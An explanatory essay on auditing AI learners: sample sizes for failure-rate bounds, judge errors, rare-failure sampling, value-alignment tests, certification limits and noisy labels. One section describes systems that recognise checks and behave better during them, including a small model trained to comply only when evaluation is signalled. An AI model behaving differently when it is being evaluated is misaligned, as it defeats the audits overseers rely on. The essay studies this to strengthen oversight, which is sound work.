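A learner can follow every correction and still have the wrong rule. Suppose an overseer corrects an AI system's decisions on 200 expense claims, all from a sales team that photographs its receipts in a phone app. For these claims, "approve if there is a receipt" and "approve if the claim came through the app" always give the same answer, so the overseer can't tell from the corrections which rule the system has learned. The rules give different answers when another team sends a paper claim with a receipt, or an app claim without one. Seeing how the system handles a single app claim without a receipt would help the overseer tell which rule it learned, while another 200 claims from the sales team wouldn't.

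### Auditing a random sample

The most direct check is to judge a random sample of new cases. If the system fails on a share p of cases, the chance that n independent checks find no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If there are no failures in n checks, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The upper limit is 1% after 300 checks with no failures and 0.01% after 30,000. At one minute per check, 300 checks take 5 hours and 30,000 take 500 hours.

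A single failure in 300 checks raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%. To support a bound of 1% despite one failure, the overseer needs 473 checks and has to plan for them in advance. Correcting and retesting until an audit has no failures is misleading. A system with a 1% failure rate passes a 300-case audit only 5% of the time, but if the corrections change nothing, it has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such audits.

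Showing that corrections have helped takes even more checks. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that you need about 3,700 checks of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

These numbers hold only if the checks are independent. If test prompts come in families of ten variations, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, 300 prompts give only about as much information as 158 independent ones. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, an Anthropic model. Its documentation says that Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and found a harmful response for four of the prompts. That gives a failure rate per prompt, but users receive single responses, and readers can't calculate the failure rate per response from the published numbers.

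The judge can also make mistakes. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which applies the same 3/n rule to drug trials, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects. If a judge misses a fifth of all failures, the bound from 300 clean checks rises from 1% to 1.25%. A judge who wrongly flags 2% of good outputs will report about six failures in 300 checks of a perfect system. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) has a language model judge a large sample, measures its mistakes on a smaller sample with known answers, and adjusts the pass mark to account for them.

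When failures are very rare, it can help to test more heavily where they cluster. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) varied the names and numbers in school maths problems. On one problem about juggling balls, 82% of a small model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The paper's method learns which inputs often fail, tests those more often and gives each of their failures less weight to compensate. If a type of input makes up 1% of all cases but half of the test, each of its failures counts as one fiftieth of a failure. The method needed up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for the same precision.

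However, Kim and colleagues used problems with known answers and left out the combinations of model and problem for which they found too few failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that this kind of weighting often gave estimates that were far too low when the 1,024 labelled samples included few of the failures that the target model produces.

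### Why the corrections can't serve as the audit

Accuracy on the corrections can be higher or lower than accuracy in use. The learner has already trained on the corrections, so a system that memorised the 200 expense claims and guessed at everything else would get all 200 right. The corrections are also an unrepresentative sample, because people and learners choose cases that are useful for training. Near misses are harder than ordinary cases, and a learner that picks its own questions leaves out the errors it makes confidently.

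A case that the model fails in an audit can become a correction, but the next audit then needs new cases. Those cases also have to resemble real ones. Kaur found that prompts in two safety benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 requests from real users. A clean result on such prompts puts no upper limit on the model's failure rate in ordinary use. The prompts may be closer to deliberate attacks, but Kaur could not test this.

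### Systems that behave differently when checked

A system that can recognise a check may behave better during it. Suppose it recognises 90% of checks and handles those correctly. Then only 30 of 300 checks provide any information, and finding no failures bounds the failure rate in real use at about 10% instead of 1%. If the system recognises every check, no number of checks can bound that rate.

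In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves a general version of this. If a system's behaviour can depend on signs that someone is evaluating it, passing a finite set of tests shows only that it behaves well under those tests. Many different systems would pass, including some that behave badly elsewhere. To show that ordinary fine-tuning can produce such a system, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model that complied when prompts openly signalled an evaluation but behaved differently when they only implied one.

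One remedy is to sample the system's real outputs after it has produced them, so that nothing distinguishes the checked cases in advance. This only suits tasks where people can still repair a mistake. Kaur recommends another remedy, running the same tests on a model known to have the fault, because a clean result means little if the tests rarely detect the fault when it is present. But if the fault is better hidden in the target than in the comparison model, the tests will look more sensitive than they are. Santos-Grueiro concludes that behavioural tests can't in general establish whether a system has the fault, and that overseers also need evidence from inside the system.

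### Testing values with a few questions

A random audit needs hundreds of checks partly because it assumes nothing about how the learner works. If we assume more, a few well-chosen questions can be enough. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) describes a kind of driving test for a robot's values. The test assumes that the robot always chooses the best action according to some reward function, and that this function is a weighted sum of features the tester knows. In the basic version, the tester also knows the right reward function.

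The robot is aligned if all behaviour that is optimal under its reward function is also optimal under the tester's. Brown and colleagues proved that this holds if the robot's weights w′ satisfy the following inequality for every state s, every best action a and every worse action b:

w′ · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) > 0

As before, μ is the expected total of each feature. These are nearly the same inequalities that demonstrations have to establish, but they are strict, so a robot that is indifferent between all outcomes fails. The tester removes the redundant inequalities and turns each remaining one into a question.

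In one example, a robot has to cross an island to reach a goal without stepping into the water. The tester needs to ask only whether the robot prefers reaching the goal to crossing more land, and whether it prefers land to water. Any robot that meets the assumptions and answers both questions correctly will behave optimally on that island.

| What the tester can ask for | Questions needed for an exact result |
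|---|---|
| The robot's reward weights | 1 |
| The robot's reward in particular states | At most one per feature |
| Preferences between two courses of action | One per inequality that matters |
| Sampled actions in particular states | No finite number is enough |

Sampling a robot's actions can't show for certain that the corrections were enough, because the robot may act differently the next time. A robot that picks a wrong action 1% of the time still passes a ten-question test about 90% of the time.

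Brown and colleagues also consider people who can't write down their reward function. In a driving simulator, they collected up to 100 preferences from a simulated person and built tests from them. One six-question test correctly classified every reward function as aligned or misaligned. When the researchers supplied the preferences themselves, accuracy peaked at 72%. Guessing would have been right about half the time, because they had aimed for an even mix of aligned and misaligned reward functions. The evidence for short tests is therefore much weaker when the values come from real people.

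Another of their theorems uses only two test environments to cover every environment with the same states and rewards. In each test, the robot can either stay where it is or gamble between the best and worst states. The odds are slightly unfavourable in one test and slightly favourable in the other, so the robot's choices show how much it values each state. Counting only two tests is somewhat misleading, because the robot has to give its complete policy for each, which means 1,996 choices in total if there are 1,000 states. The proof also leaves out robots that value all states equally, which could pass by luck.

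A learner can also estimate for itself whether it has seen enough. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a robot considers the reward functions that could explain its demonstrations and calculates a bound on how much worse than optimal its behaviour might be under them. In a 5 × 5 grid with four features, the bound was close to zero after five or six demonstrations. But it may be wrong if the true reward depends on a feature the robot can't represent.

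### Certifying a rule from examples

The strictest check is to prove from examples that a learner has exactly the right rule. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) study certificates, which are teaching sets used as tests. They show that a certificate's size can depend enormously on what else the learner could have learned.

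The clearest result concerns threshold circuits, which are networks of gates that each compare a weighted sum with a threshold. A single gate can represent the expense rule "receipt attached and not over the limit". Four examples identify this rule if the learner can only learn conjunctions. If the learner could be any circuit with up to two gates, identifying the rule takes all 65,536 ways of filling in the form's 16 yes-or-no fields, because a second gate can recognise one exact combination of answers and reverse the decision for it. There is one such faulty circuit for every combination, and each example rules out only one of them.

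If a circuit with s gates can compute the target from n yes/no inputs, certifying the target among circuits with s + 1 gates takes all 2ⁿ input combinations, provided the circuits may have at least two layers. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis proved the same for an idealised type of transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. In their result, the addition is one attention head and six extra coordinates in the network's internal representation. Some rules have short certificates before the addition, so for those rules the addition causes the difficulty.

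Allowing a fixed percentage of mistakes greatly reduces the number of examples needed, while allowing a number of mistakes that grows at most polynomially with n doesn't help much. But even a small percentage can be many cases. On a form with 40 yes/no fields, an error rate of 0.01% leaves 110 million combinations wrong.

The theorem covers every rule that a network could represent, however unlikely training is to produce it. To see what training produces, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained small transformers to recognise correct sums of binary numbers, with 150 models each for 8-bit, 10-bit and 12-bit numbers. Each model had to pass checks on up to 20,000 pairs of numbers without a mistake. On new pairs, one of the 8-bit models, ten of the 10-bit models and 44 of the 12-bit models made mistakes.

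No two of the ten faulty models for 10-bit numbers made a mistake on the same input. Ten chosen examples, one for each model, would expose them all, but a random sample would have to include 3,010,601 of the 3,145,728 test cases to have a 95% chance of doing so. This should matter little for most purposes, because none of the ten made more than 29 mistakes in the whole test. An audit that only has to establish a failure rate below 0.01% would be right to pass them.

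The theorem also applies only to evidence from a model's inputs and outputs. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis suggest looking at the model's intermediate calculations or using a trusted verifier that supplies counterexamples. They also leave open whether the biases of training make certification easier than in the worst case.

### Wrong and inconsistent corrections

So far the corrections have been right. Suppose the owner of a mail filter labels messages scoring 0.10, 0.20 and 0.29 as harmless and messages scoring 0.30 and 0.90 as spam. The owner also labels a spam message scoring 0.60 as harmless by mistake. The cut-off would have to be at most 0.30 to block the message scoring 0.30, but above 0.60 to let the mislabelled message through. No cut-off meets both conditions, so the version space is empty.

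This is inconvenient, but it reveals the mistake. Removing either the label at 0.30 or the one at 0.60 makes the rest consistent, so the owner only has to recheck those two. If both are right, the concept class must be missing something, such as the sender's identity.

A minimal set of examples has no such safeguard. If the teacher of the expense rule wrongly marks the claim without a receipt as approved, the four examples fit the rule "approve everything within the limit". A flexible learner such as a neural network may not reveal the mistake even with many examples, because it can learn the wrong label as an exception.

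Second opinions reduce such errors. If people are right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, asking a third person only when the first two disagree is as accurate as always taking a majority of three, and needs 2.18 labels per case on average. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes a method that stops collecting labels for an example once confidence in its label is high enough. In one simulation, this method used 2.75 labels per example, while the next most efficient method used 4.78. With a budget of 15,000 labels, that is enough for about 5,450 examples instead of 3,140.

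Whether to get a second label for a case or label a new one depends on the error rate and on how much it costs to obtain a case. For learners that can tolerate random errors, the number of examples needed in the worst case grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the share of wrong labels. The table uses this formula to compare labeling each case once with labeling it twice and adding a third label if the first two disagree.

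| Wrong labels | Wrong after extra opinions | Extra opinions pay off if finding a case costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 4.5 labels |
| 10% | 2.8% | 2 labels |
| 30% | 21.6% | 0.4 labels |

If unlabelled emails take no effort to collect, labelling new ones is better than getting extra opinions on ones already labelled, even when many labels are wrong. If a robot must repeat a task to produce each new case, extra opinions soon become worthwhile. They are also more useful when the learner can't cope with wrong labels. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added errors to the labels of handwritten digits and found that relabelling became more important as the share of errors rose.

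When the set of chosen examples is small, every one of them matters. If each of ten labels has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 60%. Getting extra opinions raises that chance to 93% and takes about 21 labels in total.

Sometimes the choice is between cheap labels and expert ones. In one set of experiments in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024), weak labels cost $0.10 each and good ones cost $1. Buying only weak labels worked best with budgets up to $64, buying only good ones worked best above $1,024, and a mixture worked best in between.

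Asking more people doesn't resolve a disagreement about what the rule should be. To tell such a disagreement from carelessness, the overseer can show the same people the same cases again some time later. Those who change their answers are probably making mistakes. If people stick to their answers and still disagree with each other, they may want different rules, in which case they need to agree on one before anyone corrects the learner further.

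### What to do when something looks wrong

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The learner follows every correction but fails the audit | It has learned another rule that fits, or memorised the corrections | Correct cases on which the possible rules disagree, then audit new random cases |
| The audit is clean but users report failures | The audit cases are unlike real ones, the judge misses failures, or the system recognises checks | Sample real outputs afterwards, and try the audit on a system with a known fault |
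| Failures cluster in one type of case | A missing condition or exception | Give a few corrections chosen for that type |
| Failures show no pattern | Wrong labels or too few corrections | Recheck a random sample of the corrections, and add more if they are right |
| No rule fits all the corrections | A wrong label, or a target outside the concept class | Recheck the conflicting labels, then look for a missing feature |
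| The same failure returns after several corrections | The learner can't distinguish the cases | Test whether it can, and add the missing feature if it can't |
| People correct the same case differently | Carelessness, or different ideas of the right rule | Ask them again later, and agree on a rule if they stand by their answers |
| The proxy's score rises while the expert's ratings fall | Over-optimization | Stop training and correct the proxy on the latest outputs |
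| Judges do little better than chance | The outputs are too hard for them to judge | Use specialists or break the task into parts before collecting more judgements |
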